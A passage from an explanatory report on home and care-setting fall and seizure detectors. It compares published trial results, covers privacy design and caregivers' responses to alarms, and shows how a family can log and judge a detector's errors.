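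Some hospitals use similar sensors to predict that a patient is about to get up, rather than to detect a fall. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) describes a system that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The founder of the company that makes it estimated that it can detect signs that some patients are about to get up 30 to 60 seconds before they do. Emory Healthcare recorded fewer falls on its pilot unit and extended the system to five more hospitals. Nursing routines changed along with the use of the sensor, so the project can't show how much of the decrease, if any, was due to the sensor itself. The results also don't show how well the sensor would detect someone already on the floor.

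### A bed sensor beside an armband

Bed sensors for epilepsy monitor for rhythmic shaking. In the Dutch residential-care trial of NightWatch, 14 of the adults also slept on an Emfit sensor they had been using before the trial. The Emfit alarm sounded after 10 to 16 seconds of movement at two to three cycles a second. Arends and colleagues compared the two devices over 1,097 nights and 508 major seizures.

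| Median per person | NightWatch armband | Emfit bed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all major seizures | 85% | 21% |
| Sensitivity, tonic-clonic seizures | 96% | 14% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 56% | 82% |
| False alarms per night | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The tonic-clonic figure for the armband covers all the participants who had such seizures, including some without a bed sensor.

A bed sensor that sounds so few alarms could give a family false confidence. It produced only about one false alarm a month for the typical user, and most of its alarms were true, but it missed about four in five major seizures. It gave 303 alarms in total, so it could have caught at most 303 of the 508 seizures.

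Arends and colleagues suggest that the participants' seizures explain much of the result. People with an intellectual disability often have less typical seizures, in which stiffening and jerking may alternate or the jerking may be too short to detect. The armband's movement algorithm also required 15 seconds of sustained movement, and it accounted for a median of only 8% of the armband's correct detections, with heart rate accounting for the rest. The bed sensor might do better with someone whose tonic-clonic seizures follow the usual pattern.

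The comparison favoured the armband because ten of the 14 people came from the group whose recordings the researchers had used to develop its algorithm. The research institutes also stood to receive a share of revenue from the armband's manufacturer. Neither is likely to explain a gap as large as 85% against 21%, especially as the armband did equally well in people whose recordings the researchers had not used to develop it.

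### Video detection of night-time seizures

A camera can monitor for the same rhythmic shaking from across the room. Geertsema, Thijs and colleagues (2018), in *Automated video-based detection of nocturnal convulsive seizures in a residential care setting*, used an algorithm that doesn't need to identify the person. It uses changes in brightness between frames to work out how the whole picture is sliding, rotating, stretching or shearing. It then calculates what share of this movement has a frequency of two to six cycles a second, the typical range for a convulsive seizure, and reports a seizure if the share stays above 0.51 for two seconds.

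The researchers set this threshold to catch 97% of 72 convulsive seizures filmed in hospital. Catching all 72 would have produced many more false alarms, because some recordings were poor, such as those where a caregiver blocked the view. They then tested the algorithm on stored video from residential care. It detected all 50 convulsive seizures, 78% of them within ten seconds of the first rhythmic movements. A blanket covered the person completely in 19 of the seizures, but detection was not significantly slower, presumably because the blanket shook too.

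The median was 0.78 false alarms a night, but there were more than five on four of the 24 nights tested. Scratching, fidgeting and similar behaviour caused 45% of the false alarms. Another 27% came from disturbances in the picture, such as cobwebs or a curtain cord moving in a draught. Caregivers also caused some, for example by moving a torch beam around the room.

The algorithm was less successful with children. Van Westrhenen (2023), in *Uncovering the value of autonomic signs and seizure detection in epilepsy care*, tested it on 1,661 nights of stored video of 22 children, most of them in residential care. It detected 54 of 69 convulsive seizures (78%), but all 69 occurred in six children, and the median sensitivity per child was only 54%. It also detected 117 of 161 hyperkinetic (violent) seizures, but these came from two children. It missed about nine in ten long tonic seizures, which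 involve little rhythmic shaking.

False alarms were rare, at 0.05 a night. Fifteen of the 22 children had none, and most of the 87 false alarms came from children who were awake and playing in bed. The low rate may partly reflect a stricter rule, since van Westrhenen describes an alarm that requires more than four seconds above the threshold, compared with two in the adult study. It would also help explain the extra misses. The true sensitivity may be lower than 78%, because nurses watched only a tenth of the nights in full.

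Anyone looking up this study may find much better figures, which were published before the researchers issued a correction. CURE Epilepsy's *Automated Video-Based Detection of Nocturnal Motor Seizures in Children* gives these original results, with 118 of 125 convulsive seizures and all 135 hyperkinetic seizures detected. The thesis has the corrected figures, but its comparison with bed sensors is unreliable. It gives their sensitivity as 89% and cites the trial by Arends and colleagues, where the median was 21%.

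Nelli, a commercial system with a camera and a microphone, has had a stricter test. In *Automated detection of nocturnal motor seizures using an audio‐video system*, Armand Larsen, Terney and colleagues (2022) ran it live alongside video-EEG in two Danish hospitals, with the algorithm and threshold fixed beforehand. They monitored 191 patients for 4,183 hours at night. While it was working, Nelli detected 15 of 16 major convulsive seizures (94%, 95% confidence interval 70% to 99.8%). It detected all 11 tonic-clonic seizures and four of the five hyperkinetic ones. It detected only 28 of 336 minor motor seizures, so it would not suit a parent who wants to know about every seizure.

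Unstable internet connections stopped the system from working for 441 hours, or 10.5% of the time. The published sensitivity excludes ten motor seizures that three patients had during those hours. If major seizures are equally likely during downtime, a system that catches 94% of them while connected would catch about 84% overall (0.94 × 0.895).

Nelli also gave 581 false alarms, or one every six and a half hours. Ordinary movements in sleep, such as stretching and turning over, caused 333 of them. Another 231 came from other people in view, mainly nurses, technical staff and parents. A child sleeping alone would have fewer of those, but the other causes would produce about three false alarms every four nights (350 in 3,742 hours, or 0.75 per eight-hour night). Armand Larsen and colleagues consider the overall rate too high for parents who are asleep, but manageable in an institution with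 staff awake at night.

Two of the researchers worked for Nelli's maker and held shares in it. They extracted the system's results without access to the other data, which reduces the risk of bias. The researchers who classified the seizures had not seen Nelli's detections.

| Study | Convulsive seizures caught | Hyperkinetic seizures caught | False alarms per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geertsema and colleagues, residential care | 50 of 50 | 3 of 5 | 0.78 (median) |
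| van Westrhenen, children | 54 of 69 | 117 of 161 | 0.05 (average) |
| Armand Larsen and colleagues, hospital | 11 of 11 | 4 of 5 | 1.2 (average) |

Video is therefore a reasonable alternative for detecting tonic-clonic seizures in bed when someone can't tolerate a wearable. It is worth testing on the individual first, because the algorithm's sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% between children.

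### Designing for privacy

The usual ways of protecting privacy affect what a detector can do, so the household should choose them together with the sensor. The simplest is to leave some rooms uncovered. Debard and colleagues put no cameras in bathrooms, except for one participant who had already fallen twice in the bathroom and insisted on having a camera there. A bathroom without a camera needs some other protection, such as a pull cord or a radar unit.

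Blurring can remove information that the detector needs. Debard and colleagues point out that hiding faces would defeat any method that relies on finding the head. Detection should therefore run before blurring, and only the images that someone will look at should be blurred. Heavy blurring also makes it harder to check afterwards whether an alarm was real.

Another option is to send caregivers only an outline of the person. *Social acceptance by senior citizens and caregivers of a fall detection system* (Iio, 2015) describes a nursing-home system whose range sensors measure residents' positions and heights. When it detects a fall, it sends caregivers an alert with a silhouette from the sensor that has the largest view of the person. The silhouette may show whether someone is on the floor, but probably not whether they are bleeding or conscious. It also doesn't help if a bed hides the person.

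Processing the video inside the home can improve both privacy and reliability. Geertsema and colleagues' algorithm needs only the last four seconds of video and doesn't have to store any. A later version for children analysed 366 seconds of video in 194 seconds on a desktop computer, fast enough for live use. Nelli streamed its recordings to a central computer, so a poor internet connection stopped it working. Local processing would remove that cause of downtime, although the alarm still has to reach someone. But if no image leaves the room, the person who receives the alarm has to go there to check it.

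People's acceptance of monitoring depends partly on how much control they have over it. Participants in the Belgian homes could switch the cameras off at a control panel, which protects their privacy but adds downtime. Caregivers' opinions are a poor substitute for residents' own. In the NightWatch trial, respondents rated the armband's invasion of privacy at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, but at least 30 of the 33 were nurses. Many residents had too severe an intellectual disability to answer such questions. Cameras also film roommates, visitors and night staff, and a household or care home needs their agreement too.

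## How caregivers respond to alarms

The NightWatch trial in children's homes had a camera pointed at each child's bed, so its recordings also show whether anyone came when the armband sounded. Bosch, Leijten and Thijs (2025) used these recordings in *How often do caregivers attend their child when a seizure detection device alerts*, which they describe as the first study of this question. They examined 461 true alarms from 31 children. For each one, they randomly picked a false alarm from the same child, if there was one, which gave them 311 false alarms for comparison. An alarm counted as attended if a caregiver approached the child within 15 minutes.

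Caregivers attended 64% of the true alarms, so nobody came to the bed within that time for about 166 of the seizures the armband detected. But the median attendance per child was 100%, so at least half the families came every time. The unattended alarms must have come from a minority of homes, probably those of children with many seizures. Three boys had more than half of the seizures the armband detected in the trial. If the other parents attended 90% of true alarms, the parents of these three would have attended only about 45%.

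For false alarms, the median attendance was 50%. Nine caregivers came to every alarm, true or false, and two never came at all.

Parents could not tell from the armband which alarms were true, so they probably used other information, such as noise from the child's room. The odds that parents came were almost eight times as high when the seizure made noise (odds ratio 7.73, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 16). If parents came to half of silent seizures, for example, they would come to about 89% of noisy ones. Some parents might have woken up and come without the alarm.

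Alarms counted as unattended may include some that a parent checked from bed, by listening for a moment or looking at a baby monitor, before deciding that the child was fine. On the other hand, the families knew they were being filmed, which may have made them more conscientious than usual.

### How many seizures bring someone to the bed?

The armband detected 89% of the known major seizures in this trial. If caregivers attended 64% of those detections, about 57% (0.89 × 0.64) of those seizures led to an alarm and a visit.

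The calculation assumes that the 461 alarms are typical of the trial's 492 true alarms, which is reasonable because they are nearly all of them. It leaves out parents who came to a seizure that the armband had missed. It also uses the 89% without adjustment, though that figure is probably too high because of unseen misses. With the lower estimates of 79% and 62% from the earlier discussion of this trial, the share drops from 57% to 51% and 40%. Nights when the child wasn't wearing the armband would lower it further. The 57% is a share of all seizures, and the share is much higher for a family that always comes and whose child has seizures that the armband detects well.

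Fifteen minutes is also a generous limit. A visit after 14 minutes counts the same as one after 30 seconds, but the international guideline recommends wearables where help can arrive within five minutes. MORTEMUS, an international study published in 2013, reviewed SUDEP cases in epilepsy monitoring units. Breathing and heartbeat began to fail within three minutes after a tonic-clonic seizure ended. Some patients recovered briefly, but their breathing stopped for good within 11 minutes.

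Suppose a child's seizure lasts 80 seconds and the alarm sounds after 37 seconds, the average for the wristband that Onorati and colleagues tested. If the child's breathing fails three minutes after the seizure ends, a parent has less than four minutes from the alarm to wake up, reach the room and help. So the share of seizures that get help in time to prevent a death could be well below 57%.

### Trust in alarms and trust in silence

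Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means getting on with something else, such as sleeping, while it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, because each one is evidence that the next may be false too. Misses mainly weaken reliance, because they show that silence doesn't guarantee safety. In some laboratory experiments, however, false alarms have weakened both.

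In some laboratory experiments, many participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had been true. Parents in the NightWatch trial responded much more often than that. Only 23% of the trial's alarms were true, but a family with median attendance for both true and false alarms would have gone to about 60% of them. This isn't surprising, since participants in the laboratory only lose points for ignoring an alarm, and a parent who ignores one risks the child's death.

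Bosch and colleagues found that caregivers were less likely to attend to an alarm if the child had frequent seizures (odds ratio 0.37). False alarms alone don't easily explain this, because more of these children's alarms should be true, which should give parents more reason to respond. Frequent true alarms may be exhausting in themselves. Parents who have seen many of their child's seizures may also have learned that the child usually recovers without help. That judgement is often sensible, although frequent tonic-clonic seizures raise the risk of SUDEP.

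Van Westrhenen and colleagues point out that a caregiver who arrives after a short seizure has ended may mistake a correct alarm for a false one. A slow response can therefore reduce the caregiver's trust in the detector, which may make the next response slower.

An alarm's reliability can also depend on the time of night. The hourly ratios in *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* imply that about 40% of NightWatch alarms were true between 9 and 10 p.m., but only about 12% between 8 and 9 a.m. Parents who notice this may start to ignore the morning alarms, although children also have seizures then.

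Missed events are much harder to learn from than false alarms. A mother who gets up for a false alarm finds out at once, but if the detector misses a seizure while she is asleep, she may never know. Suppose her daughter has one seizure a month, always at night. A broken detector will still be correctly silent on 29 nights out of 30. After a few quiet months, the mother may trust it completely, stop getting up to check, and move back to her own bedroom. Human-factors researchers call this complacency. A device like the Emfit bed sensor, which seldom sounded and missed most major seizures, would encourage it.

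Whether a detector makes someone safer therefore depends on what it replaces. Suppose a mother who shares a room with her daughter notices 70% of the girl's seizures. She buys a detector that catches 89%, moves to another room and responds to 90% of the alarms. She now reaches 80% of the seizures and probably sleeps better. But NightWatch caught 53% of long tonic seizures in the children's trial. If the girl mainly has seizures of that type, her mother reaches only 48% of them, and the girl is less safe than before.

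Many families use a detector in addition to their own supervision. In a survey reported in Dravet Syndrome News' *Nighttime monitoring devices used often by Dravet caregivers*, a third of the patients slept in their parents' bedroom, and most of these families also used a monitoring device.

### Do false alarms make people give up?

Users of seizure detectors complain about false alarms. *Users' perspectives and preferences on using wearables in epilepsy* (Hadady, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of what people with epilepsy and their caregivers think of detectors. In one study, adolescents wearing a smartwatch had so many false alarms that some ignored them. In others, false alarms made some users anxious or made them lose sleep. *Performance, impact and experiences of using wearable devices for seizure detection* (Sasseville, Attisso and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies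 from homes and residential care. It reports similar complaints, but also that users would tolerate false alarms if the device detected seizures well.

The largest set of figures comes from *Real-world user experience with seizure detection wearable devices in the home environment* (Hadady, Klivényi and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 242 users, most of them family members. Of these, 204 (84%) were still using their device and had done so for a median of 14 months. Those who had stopped did so after a median of six months. False alarms were the most common reason (18 people), followed by missed seizures (10). Only two people stopped because of how the device looked.

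But people who keep a device are more likely to answer a survey about it. The researchers recruited partly through the user lists of two manufacturers, Empatica and NightWatch, and they acknowledge that satisfied users may be over-represented. For example, if only half of buyers kept their device, but those who did were five times as likely to respond as those who didn't, the survey would show 83% retention.

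The reported false alarms also suggest a favourable sample. NightWatch users in the survey reported a median of 0.10 false alarms a night, compared with medians in the two NightWatch trials of 0.25 for adults in residential care and about 0.5 for children at home. People may also mean different things by a false alarm. More than 62% of caregivers in the Dravet survey defined it as a technical problem, whereas in the NightWatch trials it meant an alarm without a major seizure.

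At the end of the children's trial, families could buy the armband for €750, half the usual price. Of the 22 caregivers who answered, seven wanted to keep it, 11 did not and four were neutral. This is much less encouraging than 84%, although paying for a device is a harder test than continuing to use one already bought. The most common reason for declining, given by five caregivers, was that their child now had fewer seizures. Three blamed false alarms, two the price and one skin irritation.

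The trial also measured caregivers' strain with a 13-item questionnaire, on which a score of 7 or more indicates high stress. The mean score fell from 8.0 before the families received the armband to 7.1 after two months of use (*p* = 0.032), but only 28 of the 41 caregivers who answered the first time also answered the second. Among those 28, the mean fell from 7.9 to 7.1, according to the individual results that van Westrhenen and colleagues published. Strain decreased for 15 of them, increased for six and stayed the same for seven.

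The improvement may not be due to the armband, because the trial had no control group. Many of the children had fewer seizures during the trial than before it, which would relieve their parents with or without a detector. On average, strain fell by 1.2 points in the nine families whose child had no major seizures while using the armband, and by 0.5 points in the 18 families whose child did.

The same data allow a rough test of whether false alarms affect strain. Average strain did not improve in the seven families with at least 0.1 false alarms an hour, or more than one a night (it rose by 0.1 points), but fell by about one point in the 20 families with fewer. This is consistent with false alarms cancelling out some of the reassurance, but with so few families the difference could easily be due to chance.

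Caregivers' average sleep score improved from 7.9 to 6.7 on a scale where 21 is the worst, but the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117). Their quality of life did not change. In interviews with 23 of the parents, the researchers found that the armband's value depended on how much it eased their fear of losing their child and how well they could cope with the extra work, including false alarms.

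Reassurance is also the clearest benefit in *Seizure detection devices and health-related quality of life* (2020), a survey of 371 people with epilepsy and caregivers. Of the about 81 who used a detector, 80% said it reduced their anxiety at least moderately, and 11% said it did not help at all. Users' overall quality of life was no better than non-users', but epilepsy had already affected users' mood, sleep and independence more, so the comparison can't show whether the devices helped.

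Van Westrhenen and colleagues describe a randomised study that gave families of children with newly diagnosed epilepsy either an Epi-Care detector or an ordinary audio baby monitor. Parents' quality of life improved over time in both groups, so the improvement probably came from adjusting to the diagnosis rather than from the detector.

False alarms lead some people to stop using their devices, but many others keep using them and keep responding. Nobody has measured how quickly responses decline as false alarms increase. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* (September 2026), Bosch and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study of what determines alarm fatigue among users of seizure detectors.

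How sensitive a detector should be depends on that missing figure. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% but adds false alarms. If parents attend 64% of true alarms at the old setting, the change helps only if they still attend more than 57% at the new one (0.80 × 0.64 ÷ 0.90).

### Staff, residents and bed alarms

In a care home, the same few people answer everyone's alarms, so a false alarm rate that one household could tolerate can be unmanageable for staff. The table shows how many false alarms to expect from each of three fall sensors in a home where 40 residents wear it day and night.

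| Fall sensor | False alarms per resident | False alarms for 40 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home pendant (Lipsitz and colleagues) | One every 84 days | 3 a week |
| Plaster sensor (Scheurer and colleagues) | 0.17 a week | 7 a week |
| *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* | 0.049 an hour | 329 a week |

If each check takes five minutes, staff would spend almost four hours a day responding to alarms from the last sensor. They would spend about 15 minutes a week on alarms from the pendant, but it detected only 19% of falls.

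Experience with other alarms suggests that caregivers respond less reliably when there are too many. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* cites studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms from hospital patient monitors were false or clinically irrelevant, and staff switched alarms off, responded late or ignored them. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care (LTC)* (2019) reviewed research on fall alarms in care homes and listed every barrier the papers mentioned. Caregivers' alarm fatigue accounted for 12 of about 61 mentions. The most common barrier, with 23 mentions, was that alarms don't work as the only precaution. These are counts of mentions in papers and don't measure how often staff ignore alarms.

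The best experiments on alarms for older people concern bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient starts to get up so that a nurse can arrive before a fall. A fall detector brings someone afterwards. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study in which 52% of activations were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. Someone getting out of bed can fall in a few seconds, so that response will often be too late to prevent the fall, but the same response to a fall detector would prevent a long lie (a long time spent on the floor after a fall).

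Ronald Shorr led a trial of bed alarms, published in 2012, that covered 16 nursing units and 27,672 patients in an American hospital over 18 months. Half of the units, chosen at random, received training and technical support to encourage staff to use bed alarms. Staff in these units used an alarm on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with 2 in the other units. Fall rates changed by about the same amount in both groups (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53). Injuries from falls and the use of physical restraints also did not differ between the groups.

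The trial shows that promoting alarms made little difference to the fall rate of the whole ward, but alarms could still help some patients. In the units that promoted them, patients had an alarm on only about 6% of days. If patients with alarms had a fifth of all falls and the alarms prevented half of these, the ward's fall rate would drop by 10%, which the confidence interval doesn't rule out.

Pu and colleagues tested reducing or removing alarms in 18 Melbourne hospital wards that used them heavily. The wards made the change at random times over ten months. A committee of managers and clinicians had decided beforehand that alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days to justify their costs and side effects.

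With fewer alarms, wards had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, and the upper confidence limit was just below the committee's margin of two extra falls. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 more, and the upper limit was 3.68. Wards could therefore reduce alarms without exceeding the margin, but the trial did not establish the same for removing them. The margin is wide, since two extra falls would raise the usual rate of ten by about a fifth. Many wards also did not follow the plan, and those told to stop using alarms had done so in only 29 of 45 monthly checks.

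Patients on the wards that were meant to have no alarms said that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, although they did not rate their sleep as better overall. Pu and colleagues also cite research showing that bed alarms can restrict patients' movement and independence. *A Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) to Prevent Elderly Wandering in Hostels* describes false alarms from systems that track wandering as a nuisance to both residents and staff. In Chaudhuri's trial, more than half of the residents stopped using the device altogether.

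Alerts may bring some relief to relatives who care for someone at home. Scheffer, Levan and colleagues (2024) ran two randomised trials of a home system that monitors people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment around the clock and alerts the caregiver to possible danger, such as falls or wandering. They concluded in *In-home assistive technology protects dementia caregivers from worsening sleep efficiency* that the system protected caregivers' sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that they spend asleep. Because the groups were randomised, this is better evidence on sleep than the NightWatch trial could provide. But these caregivers had been losing sleep from watching for many kinds of trouble, so the result may not apply to a device that detects only falls.

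### Injuries, long lies and SUDEP

Direct evidence that detectors reduce harm is scarce. In the survey by Hadady, Klivényi and colleagues, 30% of users said that alarms had led to fewer injuries from seizures. The proportion was the same for devices that had passed a phase 3 trial and for those that had not, although users thought the latter missed more seizures. If alarms prevented the injuries, the better detectors should have prevented more. Only 33 people used a device that had not passed a phase 3 trial, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt the 30% figure. None of the ten studies that Sasseville and colleagues reviewed measured the effect on injuries or deaths.

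The randomised evidence on falls is about bed and chair alarms. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, state that no randomised trial of these alarms used alone has found a significant reduction in falls or falls with injury. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* reports a pooled relative risk of 0.93 from two trials, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms could prevent most falls or more than double them. A later trial of alarms triggered by wearable motion sensors found higher odds of falling while the system was in use (odds ratio 1.54), but this could also be chance.

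None of this research tested whether fall detectors shorten the time people spend on the floor. *Recognizing Bedside Events Using Thermal and Ultrasonic Readings* notes that people who can't get up after a fall are more likely to have serious injuries, go into hospital and later move into long-term care. Frailty could cause both the long time on the floor and these outcomes, so finding people sooner might not prevent them. The real-life tests by Chaudhuri and by Lipsitz and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't settle the question.

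A trial could test whether detectors reduce the number of people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall. In the Cambridge group of people over 90, 30% of those who fell lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once during the year. If a detector halved that to 15%, a trial would need only about 120 people who fall in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Because 60% of the Cambridge group fell within a year, the trial would have to enroll about 200 very old people per group. It would also need a much better detector than the nursing-home pendant, which catches too few falls, about a fifth, to achieve that reduction.

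SUDEP is far harder to study. Mann and colleagues found no direct evidence that detectors prevent it. Suppose a trial enrols people whose risk of SUDEP is 5 deaths per 1,000 a year, and prompt help would prevent half of these deaths. The trial would need about 9,400 people in each group for a year if someone came in time after every seizure, and about 33,000 if someone came in time after only 57% of seizures. A smaller trial could compare how soon someone reaches the person after each seizure, with and without a detector. It would show whether detectors bring help early enough that it might prevent a death, but not whether they save lives.

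## Setting up a detector at home and checking its errors

A household can measure a detector's false alarms, downtime and slow responses within weeks by trying it at home. Missed falls and seizures are rarer and easier to overlook, so a family has to rely mostly on published tests to judge sensitivity.

### Choosing the device and the people who respond

The first step is to write down which event should trigger an alarm. The next is to look for a device that researchers have tested on that event in people similar to the person being monitored. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management*, explain that the international guideline recommends wearables only for tonic-clonic seizures, including focal seizures that spread and become tonic-clonic.

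The Dutch neurologists' guideline, which M'Rabet, Lazeron and colleagues (2025) summarise in *De wetenschappelijke onderbouwing van de NightWatch*, is more specific. The guideline recommends detectors for people aged four and over who have tonic-clonic seizures at night every month, if someone can respond to an alarm within five minutes, and advises trying the device first. M'Rabet and colleagues wrote their summary to persuade Dutch insurers to pay for the NightWatch armband. Lazeron also led the writing of the guideline's section on seizure detection, so the two documents are not independent.

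In June 2026 the American Epilepsy Society published a position statement with the Epilepsy Foundation and the Danny Did Foundation. They advise doctors and families to agree on which seizures the device should detect, whether it is for summoning help, counting seizures or both, who will receive the alerts, and how those people will respond. They also recommend recording the plan in the patient's medical record. The three organisations distinguish epilepsy devices from ordinary baby monitors and cameras, which nobody has tested for detecting seizures. They also note that researchers have not adequately tested detectors in people of colour, for whom a trial at home is therefore especially useful.

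Advice on fall sensors is less favourable. Schoberer and Möhler (2026), in *Sensoren zur Sturzprävention und Sturzerkennung*, describe Austria's 2025 guideline, which Schoberer co-wrote. It conditionally recommends against routine use of sensors in hospitals and care homes, mainly because sensors have not been shown to prevent falls. In one pooled analysis of four hospital studies, mostly of bed sensors, patients with sensors were slightly more likely to fall (risk ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.37), perhaps because staff who trust a sensor watch less closely. This evidence doesn't show whether a detector shortens a long lie after a fall. Because the recommendation is conditional, a care home can still decide to use a sensor for a particular resident.

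The second step is to name a first responder and a backup. If a mother responds to 90% of alarms and the system passes the rest to the father, who responds to 80% of those, 98% of alarms get a response. When he is away, only 90% do, so the family should also choose someone to stand in for him. A practice alarm at three in the morning will show whether the phone rings in silent mode and how long the responder takes to reach the bed.

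Responders also need to know what to do when they arrive. For a tonic-clonic seizure, M'Rabet and colleagues advise protecting the person from injury and turning them onto their side once the seizure ends. The responder may give prescribed rescue medication, and should call an ambulance if the seizure lasts more than five minutes.

Someone responding to a fall usually has more time, but may not be able to get in. Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025), in *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*, studied about 180 people in and around Berlin who had a necklace with a fall sensor and a call button. Staff treated 55 alarms as emergencies and sent for a locksmith in 10 of them, though they cancelled some of these callouts. A neighbour with a key avoids the wait for a locksmith.

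### Four weeks with a log

The third step is a trial. M'Rabet and colleagues propose 30 days for NightWatch and report that about 90% of users in Germany find it suitable after such a trial. But someone who has seizures at random, about once a month on average, has a 37% chance of having none in 30 days. Many families therefore decide to keep a device before there has been a seizure for it to detect.

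A log makes the trial much more informative. It should include every alarm, every known miss, all downtime, how long the responder took, and possible signs of a missed seizure, such as a bitten tongue or sore muscles on waking. The invented log below is for a girl who has about one tonic-clonic seizure a month and wears an armband from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m.

| Night | Time | What happened | What her parents found | Time to reach her | Label |
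|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6:40 a.m. | Alarm | Awake and playing | 1 min | False |
| 5 | All night | No monitoring | Armband not charged | – | 10 hours' downtime |
| 8 | 2:15 a.m. | Alarm | Whole body jerking | 2 min | True |
| 9 | 6:20 a.m. | Alarm | Awake, turning over | 1 min | False |
| 13 | 11:50 p.m. | Alarm | Scratching in her sleep | 2 min | False |
| 16 | 6:55 a.m. | Alarm | Awake, kicking off the covers | 1 min | False |
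| 17 | From 1 a.m. | No monitoring | Lost connection, noticed at breakfast | – | 6 hours' downtime |
| 19 | 4:30 a.m. | Alarm | Asleep, nothing unusual | 6 min | Counted as false |
| 22 | 6:10 a.m. | Alarm | Awake and playing | 1 min | False |
| 27 | 9:40 p.m. | Alarm | Awake, waving her arms | 1 min | False |

The armband gave seven false alarms and one true alarm. It worked for 264 of the 280 hours, so it gave a false alarm about every four nights. Chance can greatly affect a count as small as seven, and the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 14 false alarms in four weeks, or 37 to 188 a year.

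One of the eight alarms was true, but the interval for that share runs from under 1% to 53%. The alarm on night 19 may also have been true, because a short seizure could have ended before anyone arrived. In that case, two of the eight alarms were true.

The single detected seizure is very weak evidence about how often the armband misses seizures. A detector that catches only half of all seizures has an even chance of catching the first one. The armband would have to catch 29 seizures in a row to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 90%, because a detector with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). The table gives the number of catches needed for other levels.

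| Sensitivity to be shown | Catches in a row | Time at one seizure a month | Time at two falls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| Above 80% | 14 | 1 year 2 months | 7 years |
| Above 90% | 29 | 2 years 5 months | 14.5 years |
| Above 95% | 59 | 4 years 11 months | 29.5 years |

If the detector misses one seizure, the family would need 46 seizures in total to show a sensitivity above 90%. They can spot a bad detector much sooner. If it misses two of the first three known seizures, a true sensitivity of 90% becomes hard to believe, because a detector that good would do so less than 3% of the time.

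This assumes the family knows about every seizure. If the bedroom has a camera, the parents can choose a few nights in advance and watch those recordings in full, whether or not the armband sounded. Shaking the armband by hand tests the connection and the phone, but not how well the device detects real seizures.

Schoberer and Möhler report that newer fall sensors often mistake ordinary movements for danger until they have been calibrated. A household with a room sensor of this kind should log the first weeks separately, or it may reject a sensor that would have improved with calibration.

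### Cutting false alarms

The fourth step is to adjust the device. Extra missed events can go unnoticed, so a family that keeps adjusting the device until the alarms stop at night could end up with one that detects very few falls or seizures.

It helps to change one thing at a time and keep the log going. Even then, a drop from seven false alarms in four weeks to three in the next four would be weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, three or fewer of the ten false alarms would fall in the second period about one time in six.

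Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more events. A family can't measure those extra misses itself, so it should prefer settings with published results, such as the stricter one on Empatica's wristband.

A stricter threshold for part of the night might do less harm. In the girl's log, four of the seven false alarms came after 6 a.m., which is unlikely to be chance because only a tenth of the monitored time fell then. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* found a similar but weaker pattern for NightWatch, with 30% of false alarms between 6 and 9 a.m., compared with the 21% expected if they were spread evenly between 7 p.m. and 9 a.m. Of the study's 2,876 alarms, 25.8% were true.

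The researchers warn that children also have seizures in the morning, so reducing sensitivity then could miss a life-threatening one. Their hourly ratios imply that about 12% to 18% of the true alarms came in those three hours. Switching the armband off at six would have missed one seizure for every five to seven false alarms it avoided. Many of the parents in the Dutch preference study would have rejected that trade-off. The researchers want a prospective trial before anyone uses thresholds that vary with the time or with whether the child is awake. They note that false alarms near waking time may disturb parents less. For this girl, a parent who is already up could take the armband off once she is awake and someone is with her.

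Requiring a second sensor to agree before the alarm sounds also removes false alarms, but it can miss many real events, as the test of NightWatch on the arm and leg showed. It is safer to let the first sensor sound the alarm. The parent can then check the second, such as a bedroom camera, to help decide how to respond, though a seizure under a thick blanket may look like sleep on camera.

A countdown lets the wearer cancel an alarm before it reaches anyone else. YourStride's *The automatic fall detection on my watch is too sensitive* describes a 20-second countdown, after which the watch calls a monitoring team. Zhao and Wang consider quick cancellation an important way to reduce the burden of false alarms. But wearers may cancel a real alarm because they are confused or embarrassed, or because they feel fine after hitting their head. If the wearer is asleep, a countdown only helps if it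 wakes them.

The countdown should end in a call unless the wearer cancels it. A device that calls only if the wearer confirms the fall would fail many of the people who need it. In Fleming and Brayne's study of people over 90, those who fell alone and couldn't get up usually didn't use their call alarms. This was most common in care homes, where the alarm went unused in 62 of 66 such falls.

### Retraining on false alarms

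A detector can also be improved using its own errors. Researchers tried this in 2025 with a fall detector that used motion data from a smartwatch and from a phone worn on the opposite hip. They first trained it on data from 16 students who fell onto an air mattress and performed eight everyday activities. Ten students then used it at home for three hours a day over three days, tapping the watch to record whether each alarm was correct. Going downstairs and lifting heavy objects, which were not in the training data, often set it off.

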